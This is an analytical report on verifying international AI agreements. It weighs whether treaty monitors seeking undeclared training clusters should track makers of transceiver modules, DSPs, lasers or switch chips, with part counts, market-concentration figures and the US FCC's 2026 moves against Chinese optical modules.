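# Monitoring DSP chips, lasers and switch chips instead of optical transceiver modules to find undeclared AI clusters

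## The network parts of an AI cluster and why a treaty monitor would track them

Developers train the largest AI models on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A training run uses thousands of accelerators at once, joined by a network of cables, optical fibers and switches so that they work as one machine. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit such runs. These agreements would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Verification includes finding undeclared clusters, which are large groups of networked accelerators that their owners have not reported as the agreement requires.

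Investigators looking for a state's hidden training cluster would usually check the sales records of companies that sell accelerators. Sales of network parts could also reveal a large cluster, which contains thousands of them, many made by other companies. Some of these companies assemble transceiver modules, which plug in at each end of an optical fiber and convert electrical signals to light and back. Others, further up the supply chain, make the chips and lasers inside the modules, or the chips inside network switches. A monitor with limited staff and legal access would have to choose where in that chain to look.

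A treaty monitor would track purchases because the buildings that house AI chips are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, cites counts by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to the company that owns them, but it identified the facilities that house only 15 percent. Epoch AI was cataloging sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find more. But Epoch AI also relied partly on permits and company documents, which a state hiding a cluster would not publish.

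Smaller sites are even harder to find. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect data centers with 100,000 accelerators to be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a site with 5,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which draws about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts (quoted in *How to Catch a GPU*), and a 6-megawatt site would not stand out among them.

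### Why training needs a fast network

In each step of training, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software calculates how to change every parameter (one of the billions of numbers that determine the model's output) to reduce the error. These proposed changes are called gradients. To spread the work, a developer copies the model onto many accelerators and gives each copy a different share of the batch. Each copy produces different gradients, so the accelerators have to average them before the next step to keep the copies identical.

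The gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. In the common averaging method, ring all-reduce, the accelerators pass pieces of the gradients around a ring twice, so each one sends nearly 400 gigabytes per step. That takes 8 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a common port speed in H100 clusters. It takes a little over two minutes at 25 gigabits per second, and almost an hour at the 1 gigabit per second of a good home connection. A training run has many thousands of steps. Real systems reduce this traffic by splitting the model so that each accelerator holds only a part of it, but the accelerators must then send additional data within every step to exchange intermediate results.

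Training needs so much more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model to answer users) that verification researchers have based rules on the difference. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts accelerators in separate machines as one cluster if the links between those machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out of it. Such a pod could still answer users in text, but it could not exchange gradients with other pods fast enough to join a large training run.

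Researchers are also finding ways to train across distant sites, for instance by exchanging gradients less often. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits a run on 100,000 accelerators among 20 sites of 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to cheat could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues go further and assume for planning purposes that decentralized training loses almost no efficiency. Splitting a run makes it harder to find by searching for one enormous building, but it does much less to reduce the number of network parts, since the 5,000 accelerators within each site would normally still exchange data at full speed.

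### The path of one signal

Data going from one accelerator to another in a different rack typically takes this route:

1. The accelerator hands the data to a network card, which cuts it into packets and marks each packet with its destination.
2. The card sends the packets as electrical pulses to a transceiver module plugged into the server. At these speeds copper blurs the pulses within a few meters, which is why longer links use light.
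3. Inside the module, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the pulses and re-times them.
4. A driver, which is a small amplifier, raises the DSP's output to the voltage that the optical parts need.
5. A laser supplies the light, and a modulator varies its brightness to carry the data. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has both on one chip of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light well. The alternative is a continuous-wave (CW) laser, which gives a steady beam, with a separate modulator on a silicon chip, an approach called silicon photonics.
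6. The fiber carries the light to a second module, at the switch. There a photodetector converts the light into a faint current, a receiver amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage, and another DSP recovers the data.
7. The switch chip reads each packet's destination and forwards it through the right port. The packet then goes through another module and another fiber, either to a further switch or to the network card of the receiving accelerator.

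Every module sends and receives data, so it contains both a transmitter and a receiver. It has several lanes, or parallel data paths. A module rated at 800 gigabits per second has eight lanes of 100 gigabits or four of 200. One DSP typically serves all the lanes, but each lane needs its own modulator and photodetector. The number of lasers depends on the design, because an EML serves one lane while a CW laser can light several.

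A cluster of 5,000 accelerators would need roughly 20,000 optical modules but only about 120 switch chips, assuming that each accelerator has one 400-gigabit port, that two tiers of switches use chips with 128 such ports, and that every link is optical with one module at each end. To avoid bottlenecks, the first tier needs as many links up to the second as it has down to the accelerators, which makes 10,000 links in total. The module count falls if the builder uses copper cable for the shortest links or buys modules that serve two ports each. Some newer designs also leave out the DSP or move the optics into the same package as the switch chip.

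### Who sells to whom

The parts reach a data center through a chain of sales. A supply layer is the group of firms that makes one kind of part.

- Wafer suppliers sell thin discs of crystal. Silicon wafers go to foundries, and indium phosphide wafers go to laser fabs.
- Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture chips to other companies' designs, including DSPs and switch chips. Laser fabs make the EMLs and CW lasers and sell them to module assemblers, though some of the companies that own laser fabs assemble modules too.
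- Chip designers pay the foundries and sell the finished chips under their own names. DSPs go to module assemblers and switch chips to switch builders.
- Module assemblers put the DSP, driver, laser, modulator, photodetector and receiver amplifier into one housing and test it. Their customers are switch builders, server makers and data center operators.
- Switch builders mount switch chips on circuit boards, add power supplies and cooling, and sell complete switches.
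- Data center operators buy switches, modules and servers, either directly or through distributors, and install them.

What a monitor can learn from a record depends on where the record sits in this chain. An invoice for modules names the data center operator, or a distributor or shell company acting for it, while an invoice for DSPs names a module assembler. With the DSP designers' records alone, a monitor could estimate how many modules the assemblers were able to make, but couldn't tell which site received them. To trace parts to a site, the monitor would need to reconcile records from several layers of the chain.

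### What verification proposals say about suppliers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden clusters separately from checks on known ones. In their framework, a verifier has to rule out undeclared clusters both at standalone sites and inside data centers it already knows about. They reason that a violator will exploit the part of the system least likely to catch it. Even flawless inspection of declared sites therefore helps little if the search for undeclared clusters is poor.

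To find undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on tracking accelerators from manufacture to destruction, hardware that blocks unapproved work, and information from whistleblowers, interviewees and intelligence agencies. They list information from data center suppliers among 15 supplementary methods, meaning methods that are too limited to complete any verification task or that a state could clearly get around. The two-sentence entry notes that data centers have many specialized components besides AI chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden site, but it does not name any of the components. Baker and colleagues add that evading a weak method can expose a state to a stronger one. For example, a state that builds underwater to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, and someone at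 that firm may talk. A state that had to place an unusual order with one of a handful of laser makers would run the same risk.

Network equipment has a much larger role elsewhere in their report, as taps that record traffic between accelerators. But a verifier can install taps only in clusters it knows about.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on trade records. It describes ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs. One is customs analysis, which looks for regions importing far more GPUs or "other critical components" than their declared facilities need. Another is financial intelligence, in which banks flag unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware. The paper does not specify the other components, but its list of methods does mention network cards, as a place to put firmware that would report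 when someone connects more chips than the rules allow.

Wasil and colleagues also write that a state could defeat customs analysis by making chips at home or using older ones, and financial monitoring by buying through shell corporations. Domestic chipmaking is probably the best reason to watch network parts as well. A state that makes its own accelerators leaves no import record of them, but it may still have to buy lasers, DSPs or switch chips abroad. Shell corporations, however, can buy modules as easily as GPUs.

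Scher and Thiergart make the fullest argument for tracking accelerators instead of hunting for data centers. They argue that a 6-megawatt site is hard to spot, and that accelerators are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, since non-AI work accounts for over 80 percent of data center power consumption. They add that the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch. They propose a registry of key production facilities, based on a thorough assessment of current bottlenecks, and documents that follow components from one firm to the next. Their plan uses network equipment mainly to limit bandwidth between accelerators that inspectors have already located. Their point about closeness to AI weakens the case for tracking network parts, because ordinary cloud data centers also buy modules and switches. A large unexplained order of modules would give inspectors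 a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that anyone was training a model.

The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues concentrates on cooperative checks of what accelerators compute. They think satellite images and other unilateral methods can show in broad terms what a state is doing, such as investing in computing or power infrastructure, but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. Their survey of verification components has headings for personnel, digital systems, electrical infrastructure and secure enclosures, but none for network equipment or its manufacturers.

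Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes network equipment in its legal definitions, where it counts as "AI hardware" along with power supplies and cooling equipment. States would have to submit a register of their clusters, including how the accelerators are interconnected, and update it at least every 90 days. The provisions on production are narrower. They cover accelerators and the steps in making them, including the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged with the accelerator), and leave any other "relevant hardware" to an unwritten annex.

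The draft's plan for supply-chain tracking would collect several years of sales records from accelerator makers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq) and from server vendors such as Dell and Supermicro. It lists no company as a supplier of modules, lasers or switch chips, though Nvidia's records would cover some network equipment because Nvidia sells that too. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought accelerators through traceable channels at some point, but they also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The sellers' records for those accelerators stop at a buyer who isn't the final user, so a separate trail of network parts would be most useful in those cases.

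None of the five proposals appears to compare the makers of DSPs, lasers or switch chips with module assemblers as targets for monitoring. Aaron Scher is an author of three of the five, so their common focus on accelerators carries less weight than five independent judgments would. For accelerators, Scher and colleagues justify their choice of what to monitor by counting suppliers. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. They give no such count for network parts.

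## How to judge whether a supply layer is worth monitoring

Governments can regulate computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply physical goods, officials can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps of production. These properties describe AI hardware in general. To choose between modules, DSPs, lasers and switch chips, a monitor needs more specific tests:

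1. Do only a few companies make the part?
2. Is the part hard to replace with something else, and hard for a new company to make?
3. Would the governments with authority over the makers cooperate?
4. Does a cluster need few units per accelerator?
5. Does little of the supply go to uses outside AI?
6. Can an inspector who finds a unit trace it back to its sale?

### Counting the makers

A monitor would have to obtain and audit the sales records of every company that makes the part, so fewer makers mean less work and fewer ways for a sale to escape notice. The simplest measure is the top-three share, the combined market share of the three largest makers. For EMLs, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) puts it at about 72 percent.

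Antitrust agencies prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent score 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800, while a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* on mergers calls a market highly concentrated if its HHI exceeds 1,800, which is between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for a score of 3,800.

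The index can differ between markets with the same top-three share. A top-three share of 72 percent could mean three firms with 24 percent each, which together contribute 1,728 points, or one firm with 60 percent and two with 6 percent each, which together contribute 3,672.

Both measures can mislead a treaty monitor, though, because small firms barely affect them. Suppose one market has a firm with 80 percent of sales and twenty firms with 1 percent each, while another has four firms with 25 percent each. The first has an HHI of 6,420 and the second 2,500, but the monitor would need records from 21 firms in the first and only four in the second. A state building a hidden cluster might get everything it needs from one of the twenty small firms. A more useful measure is the number of firms it takes to cover nearly all of the supply.

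### Why concentration alone does not make a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a supply layer with so few makers, and so few substitutes, that watching or controlling those makers covers nearly all supply. A layer can have a high HHI, a measure of market concentration, and still be far from a chokepoint, as gallium is. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, gives gallium production an index of 9,804 because China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. But gallium also goes into LEDs and radio chips, inspectors could not trace it to a data center, and the government holding the records might be one the monitor wants to check.

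Market shares show where customers buy now, which can differ from where they could buy. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) warns that measures based on current trade can make habit and preference look like real constraints. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the power of a chokepoint also depends on switching costs, inventories, how long it takes to build new capacity, and qualification periods. During a qualification period, a customer tests a new supplier's part before buying it in volume. A state building a secret cluster could shorten this period by accepting more failures than a commercial buyer would.

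A state building an undeclared cluster could also pay more than a commercial buyer would. *Nvidia reveals plan to scale AI 'factories' with co-packaged optics* (2025) covers a 2025 speech in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of optical modules at $6,000 per accelerator, or $1,000 for each of six modules. At that price, paying double for modules from an unmonitored maker would add only $6,000 to the cost of each accelerator, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A monitor should therefore count a part as a substitute if it works at all, even if no commercial buyer would choose it.

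New makers can also appear. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) cites China's restriction of rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Within several years, Japanese companies and government agencies had built other supply chains and developed substitutes. Monitoring may give honest buyers less reason than an embargo does to look for other suppliers, since their orders still arrive, but a state that intends to cheat has as much reason as ever.

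A monitor could borrow the standard that antitrust agencies apply to new entrants. The Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence* guidance says entry should be "timely, likely, and sufficient" to counteract the harm from a merger. "Sufficient" there means large enough to restore competition in a whole market. A treaty monitor has to count much smaller entrants, because a factory that could supply only one cluster would defeat the monitoring.

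### Governments that could obtain the records

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* distinguishes two advantages that states gain from authority over the hubs of a global network. They can deny others access to the network (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from it (the panopticon effect). A monitor looking for undeclared clusters mainly needs the information. Farrell and Newman argue that to use either advantage, a state needs both effective jurisdiction over the hubs and suitable domestic institutions. A treaty would therefore need governments that can make companies disclose their records and are willing to share what they find.

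A government hiding a cluster could order companies on its territory to falsify their records. A supply layer is therefore a poor target for monitoring if the states most likely to cheat have their own makers, even small ones. It is a better target if production crosses several borders. For example, if an American company designs a chip and a foundry in Taiwan makes it, both governments could report how many units the foundry shipped, and the monitor could compare the figures.

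### What a missing unit would mean

If a cluster needs few units of a part per accelerator, each unit missing from the records could connect many accelerators. The monitor can also log each unit instead of relying on totals, because there are fewer to track. But a small number of parts is easier to smuggle or stockpile.

A suspicious order is harder to notice when a part has many uses outside AI. Bromley and colleagues note that goods with wide civilian use are produced in larger quantities and are easier to get even when another state restricts them, because a government can draw on civilian inventories. Modules and switch chips have many uses outside AI, but the fastest versions have fewer. *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025) compares two data centers with 100,000 servers each. The transceivers draw 2.3 megawatts in a traditional cloud data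 center and 40 megawatts in an AI data center. Shainer runs Nvidia's networking business and was promoting a product that saves this power, and power is only a rough guide to the number of parts. Still, the gap suggests that a monitor could exclude many ordinary buyers by tracking only fast parts, although a state hiding a cluster could then build its network from a larger number of slower ones.

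Tracing parts after they are sold lets inspectors work back from one found at an undeclared site to the company that diverted it. It also stops a state from showing them the same parts at two declared sites. Modules are fairly easy to identify because they plug in from outside and store a serial number that the switch or server can read. To trace a DSP or laser without taking the module apart, inspectors would need the assembler's records of which chips went into which module.

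### A cluster of 65,536 accelerators

An example shows how much the number of parts differs from layer to layer. Suppose each accelerator has one 800-gigabit port, and the builder uses switch chips with 64 such ports, like Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, launched in 2022. Suppose also that the network is non-blocking, meaning that every accelerator can send data at full speed at the same time.

Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, describe how to build such a network from identical switches in three tiers, an arrangement called a fat tree. If each switch has *k* ports, the network can connect *k*³/4 machines. With *k* = 64, the count goes as follows:

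- The network has 64 groups of switches, called pods. Each pod has 32 switches in the bottom tier and 32 in the middle tier.
- Each bottom switch connects to 32 accelerators and uses its other 32 ports to reach the middle tier. That makes 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 accelerators.
- The pods contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 switches, and a top tier of 32 × 32 = 1,024 switches joins the pods together. With one chip per switch, the total is 5,120 switch chips.
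- There are 65,536 links from the accelerators to the bottom tier, as many from the bottom to the middle, and as many again from the middle to the top, or 196,608 in all.
- If every link is optical, it has a module at each end, which makes 393,216 modules. With one DSP per module, the cluster needs 393,216 DSPs.

Counting ports gives the same number of modules. The switch chips have 5,120 × 64 = 327,680 ports and the accelerators have 65,536, which makes 393,216 in total. That is six modules per accelerator, the ratio Huang used when he said a million GPUs would need six million transceivers. *AI Fabric 拓撲*, a guide from the networking vendor IP Infusion, also gives about 65,000 accelerators as the theoretical limit for three tiers of 64-port switches.

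An eight-lane 800G module needs eight EMLs, or about 3.1 million for the cluster. Shainer likewise counts eight lasers in a conventional 1.6-terabit module. Marvell's *Silicon Photonics Comes of Age*, based on a 2024 company talk, gives four EMLs for an eight-channel module, which doesn't match one laser per lane.

With silicon photonics, the cluster needs far fewer lasers. Marvell describes four lanes sharing each CW laser, or two lasers per module. *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (2025), a paper on faster optical links, says that designs with a separate fiber for each channel can run eight channels on one or two lasers. But Lumentum's *800G 2×DR4 OSFP Transceiver Module*, a commercial product with eight lanes, contains four lasers. At two to four lasers per module, the cluster needs between 786,432 and 1,572,864 CW lasers.

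| Part | Units in the cluster | Units per accelerator | Accelerators that 1,000 units could connect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Switch chips | 5,120 | 0.08 | 12,800 |
| Transceiver modules | 393,216 | 6 | 167 |
| DSPs | 393,216 | 6 | 167 |
| CW lasers (silicon photonics) | 786,432 to 1,572,864 | 12 to 24 | 42 to 83 |
| EMLs (instead of CW lasers) | 3,145,728 | 48 | 21 |

Switch chips do best by this test. A monitor could log 5,120 serial numbers without much trouble, whereas tracking 3.1 million EMLs individually would be a large job even for one cluster. But if all AI clusters used the same network design and nobody else bought the parts, a cluster with about 0.3 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide would also have about 0.3 percent of the modules, lasers and switch chips that connect them. Sales to other users would make its share of these parts even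 smaller. If the records had an error of 1 percent, the totals alone could not reveal the cluster in any layer.

The number of modules is a steadier guide to a cluster's size than the number of switch chips. In a non-blocking network, the number of modules per accelerator is twice the number of tiers, so it falls from six with three tiers to four with two. With two tiers of 128-port chips, one switch chip serves about 43 accelerators instead of 13. A monitor that found that 1,000 switch chips were missing would not know whether they could connect 13,000 accelerators or 43,000.

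Real clusters differ from the example in several ways:

- If all the links between accelerators and the bottom tier were copper, the cluster would need four modules per accelerator instead of six.
- Large clusters often have fewer links in the upper tiers or use another layout altogether. Lockwood, in notes on supercomputer networks, attributes this to the cost of a full three-tier tree.
- Some accelerators have more than one port. Builders may also split the bandwidth among several parallel networks, called planes. In The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, Broadcom's Peter Del Vecchio explains that going from one 200-gigabit link per accelerator to four would multiply the number of switches by four.
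- Converge Digest describes an 800G module with four faster lanes, which needs half as many EMLs.
- The example leaves out spare parts, storage networks and the separate links that join accelerators within a server or rack.

Because of these differences, the totals poorly predict what a particular cluster would buy. The differences can change the ratio of modules to switch chips severalfold, but a cluster would still need many times more lasers than switch chips.

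### Tracking accelerators instead

The obvious alternative is to track the accelerators and the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracing chips from manufacturing equipment to the people who use them. Such a system might make a separate record of lasers or switch chips seem redundant.

Accelerators do very well on the six tests. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86 percent of them and that TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory, which gives that layer an HHI of 4,174. A monitor that counted accelerators directly would also not have to estimate their number from other parts.

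It may also be possible to verify roughly where an AI chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server at a known location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. A laser or a module has no comparable way to authenticate itself to a distant server.

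The case for monitoring network parts is that tracking accelerators could miss those that are home-made or smuggled. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and operate data centers to find accelerators at undeclared sites. That equipment includes network parts.

A second check helps only by catching clusters that the first one misses. Suppose accelerator tracking has a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden cluster and network records have a 50 percent chance. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 10 percent. If network records always fail when accelerator tracking does, the chance stays at 20 percent.

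A state that makes its own accelerators may still import their memory. Records from the three memory makers could then reveal the program without any network data. Network parts become important if the state also makes its own memory or has stockpiled it.

Such a state might make some network parts too. Switch chips and DSPs are logic chips, like accelerators, so a foundry that can produce accelerators may also be able to produce them. The Next Platform reported in 2025 that Huawei was designing its own switch chips and relying on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which was then limited to 7-nanometer production. Less advanced chips would make the network more expensive, since it takes six switch chips with half the bandwidth to replace one, but a determined state could accept that. Lasers require indium phosphide and different factories, so a state's success with accelerators is weaker evidence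 that it can make lasers. If the state's accelerators were weaker, it would also need more of them, and more network parts to connect them, to do the same training, which would help the monitor somewhat.

A monitor could look for smuggled accelerators by checking whether the site where a buyer claims to have installed them also bought a plausible number of modules and switch chips. If 65,536 accelerators supposedly went into a data center that bought only enough modules for 10,000, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. A careful smuggler could avoid the mismatch by ordering the network parts through the same shell company and sending everything on together. This would cost more and involve more suppliers, any of whom might notice something odd, but would not be especially difficult.

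Avellar points out that the delay-based check reveals little about accelerators in transit or in a warehouse. Network records might help fill this gap. Network parts often come from other companies in separate shipments, so an order for them could expose a planned cluster before anyone switches on its accelerators. But the agencies that would have to read these records are already short of resources. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar. If the bureau had to move staff from tracking accelerators to checking millions of modules, it could easily find fewer hidden clusters.

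A monitor should start with accelerators and their memory, and add a network layer only if doing so doesn't weaken that work. Baker and colleagues aim for verification methods that are largely independent of one another, and a monitor should choose layers with the same aim. Records from a laser maker that sells no accelerators would add more than Nvidia's own records of switch sales, because a shell company that fooled Nvidia when buying accelerators could buy switches under the same false name.

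## Transceiver module makers

A monitor tracking network parts would naturally start with the companies that assemble transceiver modules, because their records lead most directly to a data center. Monitoring the makers of DSPs, lasers or switch chips is worthwhile only if it works better than monitoring the module makers.

### Market shares

The largest module maker is Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company that sells mostly to American cloud providers. Estimates of its market share differ because analysts measure different things. The market research firm Cignal AI counts revenue from optical components for data centers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) counts revenue from finished modules. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) estimates factory capacity instead of sales. Caixin Global gives a figure for only the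 fastest modules, a figure that The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* attributes to LightCounting, another research firm.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Innolight | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cignal AI | First quarter of 2026 | Datacom optical component revenue ($7.7 billion) | 34% | About 60% |
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | Datacom module revenue | About 27% | About 60% |
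| TrendForce | 2026 (estimate) | Contract manufacturing capacity | Not given | About 56% |
| Caixin Global | Reported in 2026 | Modules at 800G and above | Over 60% with Eoptolink | Not given |

Some of the gap between 27 and 34 percent is probably due to timing, since Cignal AI put Innolight at 25 percent a year earlier. The analysts also disagree about second place. Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second, another Chinese company, with $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 against Innolight's $2.6 billion, while Counterpoint ranks the American company Coherent second, with about 17 percent of module revenue in 2025.

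The market for fast modules is already highly concentrated. Innolight and Eoptolink together hold over 60 percent, so they alone add more than 30² + 30² = 1,800 points to its HHI, which puts it above the Department of Justice's threshold for that label. The top-three share for EMLs is not enough to show that the EML market also passes the threshold.

A monitor would also need records from the smaller makers. Cignal AI, Counterpoint Research and TrendForce together name at least nine companies that sell modules, and contract manufacturers also build them for other brands. These companies are still few enough to audit.

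Small makers matter more for small clusters than for large ones. Applied Optoelectronics, an American company, had $81 million in datacom component revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about 1 percent of Cignal AI's total. At Huang's price of $1,000 each, the modules for the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators would cost $393 million, which is more than a year of the company's datacom revenue at that rate. The 20,000 modules for a cluster of 5,000 accelerators would cost at most $20 million, or about three weeks of that revenue.

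### Governments with access to the records

The larger problem is that China has jurisdiction over the main module makers. Chinese companies ship more than 70 percent of 800G and 1.6-terabit modules, according to Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, and China is one of the states that other parties to a treaty would most want to check. The operator of a hidden Chinese cluster could buy from Innolight or Eoptolink without any module crossing a border, so customs data would not include the sale, and the government could order both companies to leave it out of their books. The best outside evidence would come from the foreign suppliers of the DSPs and lasers in those modules.

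Such an order would be large for the Chinese market. Caixin Global reports that overseas customers accounted for over 90 percent of the two companies' sales in 2025. If that was still true in early 2026, they sold at most $370 million of optical components in China in the first quarter, slightly less than the modules for the example cluster would cost. Many employees would know about a sale of that size, and one of them might reveal it. An auditor would also notice it in the real accounts, but might never get to see them.

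China could learn about American clusters from Innolight's records, which would show which American companies were buying modules and how many. Innolight earned 61.7 percent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. An American operator could avoid this monitoring by buying from Coherent or Lumentum. Module records would therefore be most useful for monitoring a state that has no module makers of its own, provided that China and the United States both shared their records.

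### Relabeling and assembly abroad

A module may not carry the name of the company that made it. Innolight does business outside China as TeraHop. A switch builder such as Cisco can put its own label on an Innolight module, and contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet build modules for Nvidia and others. Cignal AI asks whether a module would count as Chinese if it were assembled in Malaysia with a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics and sold by TeraHop.

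Relabeling can also make a monitor's count inaccurate. If Innolight and Cisco both report the same module, the monitor counts it twice. If only resellers report, the monitor misses any modules that the manufacturer sells directly to other customers. To avoid both errors, the monitor would need records that match each manufacturer's serial number with the reseller's.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorize most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them, already has trouble tracking relabeled products. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) explains that a reseller can get its own identification number for a rebranded device without disclosing who holds the original authorization. If one version turns out to be unsafe, the FCC has no quick way to find the others. In 2024, researchers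 found security flaws in doorbell cameras from Eken. Soon afterwards, another company, Converge Beauty, obtained new numbers for electrically identical cameras, with paperwork that Eken employees had signed.

Tracking modules by country of origin works even less well. Innolight and Eoptolink have built high-volume production lines in Thailand, and Counterpoint Research reports that final assembly, testing and shipping for American orders often take place in Southeast Asia. Wallstreetcn writes that by 2025 the foreign plants of leading Chinese makers such as Innolight could alone meet American demand. An importer may declare these modules as Thai, and a search of customs records for Chinese modules would miss them. Cignal AI calls any rule based on country of origin "straightforward to route around," because a company can move the last steps of production.

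A rule that names companies applies wherever they build their factories, though they can still avoid it by working through partners. In 2026 TFC, a Chinese maker of optical parts, took a 35 percent stake in a new Singapore company through a subsidiary. Wallstreetcn describes the venture as a way around American restrictions on Chinese firms. A monitor would have to decide whether a company belongs on its list when a Chinese firm owns 35 percent of it. It could avoid the question by requiring records from every factory that makes modules, whoever owns it.

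The move abroad also helps a monitor, because the Thai government could obtain records from factories in Thailand and let inspectors visit them. But those factories mainly serve foreign customers. TrendForce expects the export and domestic supply chains to become more separate, and a hidden Chinese cluster would most likely get its modules from the domestic chain.

The FCC has proposed a rule that would reveal who actually made a relabeled module. Companies applying for authorization would have to name the producer of every component and where it was made, and update the list within 30 days of any change. The FCC estimates that this hardware list would cost up to $10,000 per product. It is also considering a narrower version limited to critical parts such as semiconductors and optical transceivers. The list would not show how many units the maker sold or who bought them, because the FCC authorizes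 models and does not track individual units.

### The American plan to ban Chinese modules

In 2026 the US government considered barring new Chinese modules from the country. The FCC would probably do this through its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), companies can keep selling models that the FCC authorized before a listing, but new models of listed equipment cannot get authorization. The list used to name particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, including drones and routers.

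On July 22 the FCC adopted a rule that it will not authorize new devices containing "logic-bearing" parts from companies on the list if it would refuse the same device made by those companies. The definition covers digital parts that run at more than 9,000 cycles per second, which would include a DSP. But the rule applies only to companies on the list, which did not include Innolight or Eoptolink. The FCC declined to extend it to every company controlled by a foreign adversary, citing a lack of evidence in the record and practical difficulties.

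In early August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a separate ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials feared that China could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centers. Cignal AI saw no real security risk, arguing that a module only converts signals and has no management connection of its own. It also doubted that the ban would last. TrendForce said it was still unclear whether a module would count as Chinese based on its maker's nationality, the maker's presence on the list or the location of the factory.

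In September, several news outlets reported that Chinese modules had avoided FCC restrictions. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) connected this to the FCC's new rules on logic-bearing parts. The *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, had scheduled the final rule for publication on September 11, but the FCC had adopted it in July, before Reuters reported the proposed ban. The absence of Chinese modules from the rule therefore did not mean that officials had dropped the ban.

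*Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reported in November that the data centre ban was moving forward but that the administration could still shelve it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cisco had met White House officials earlier in the year. Executives had warned that American companies could need up to a decade to comply, though they had an obvious incentive to give a high estimate. One person familiar with the matter said the companies had also raised the possibility that China would retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide, which American module makers need for their lasers.

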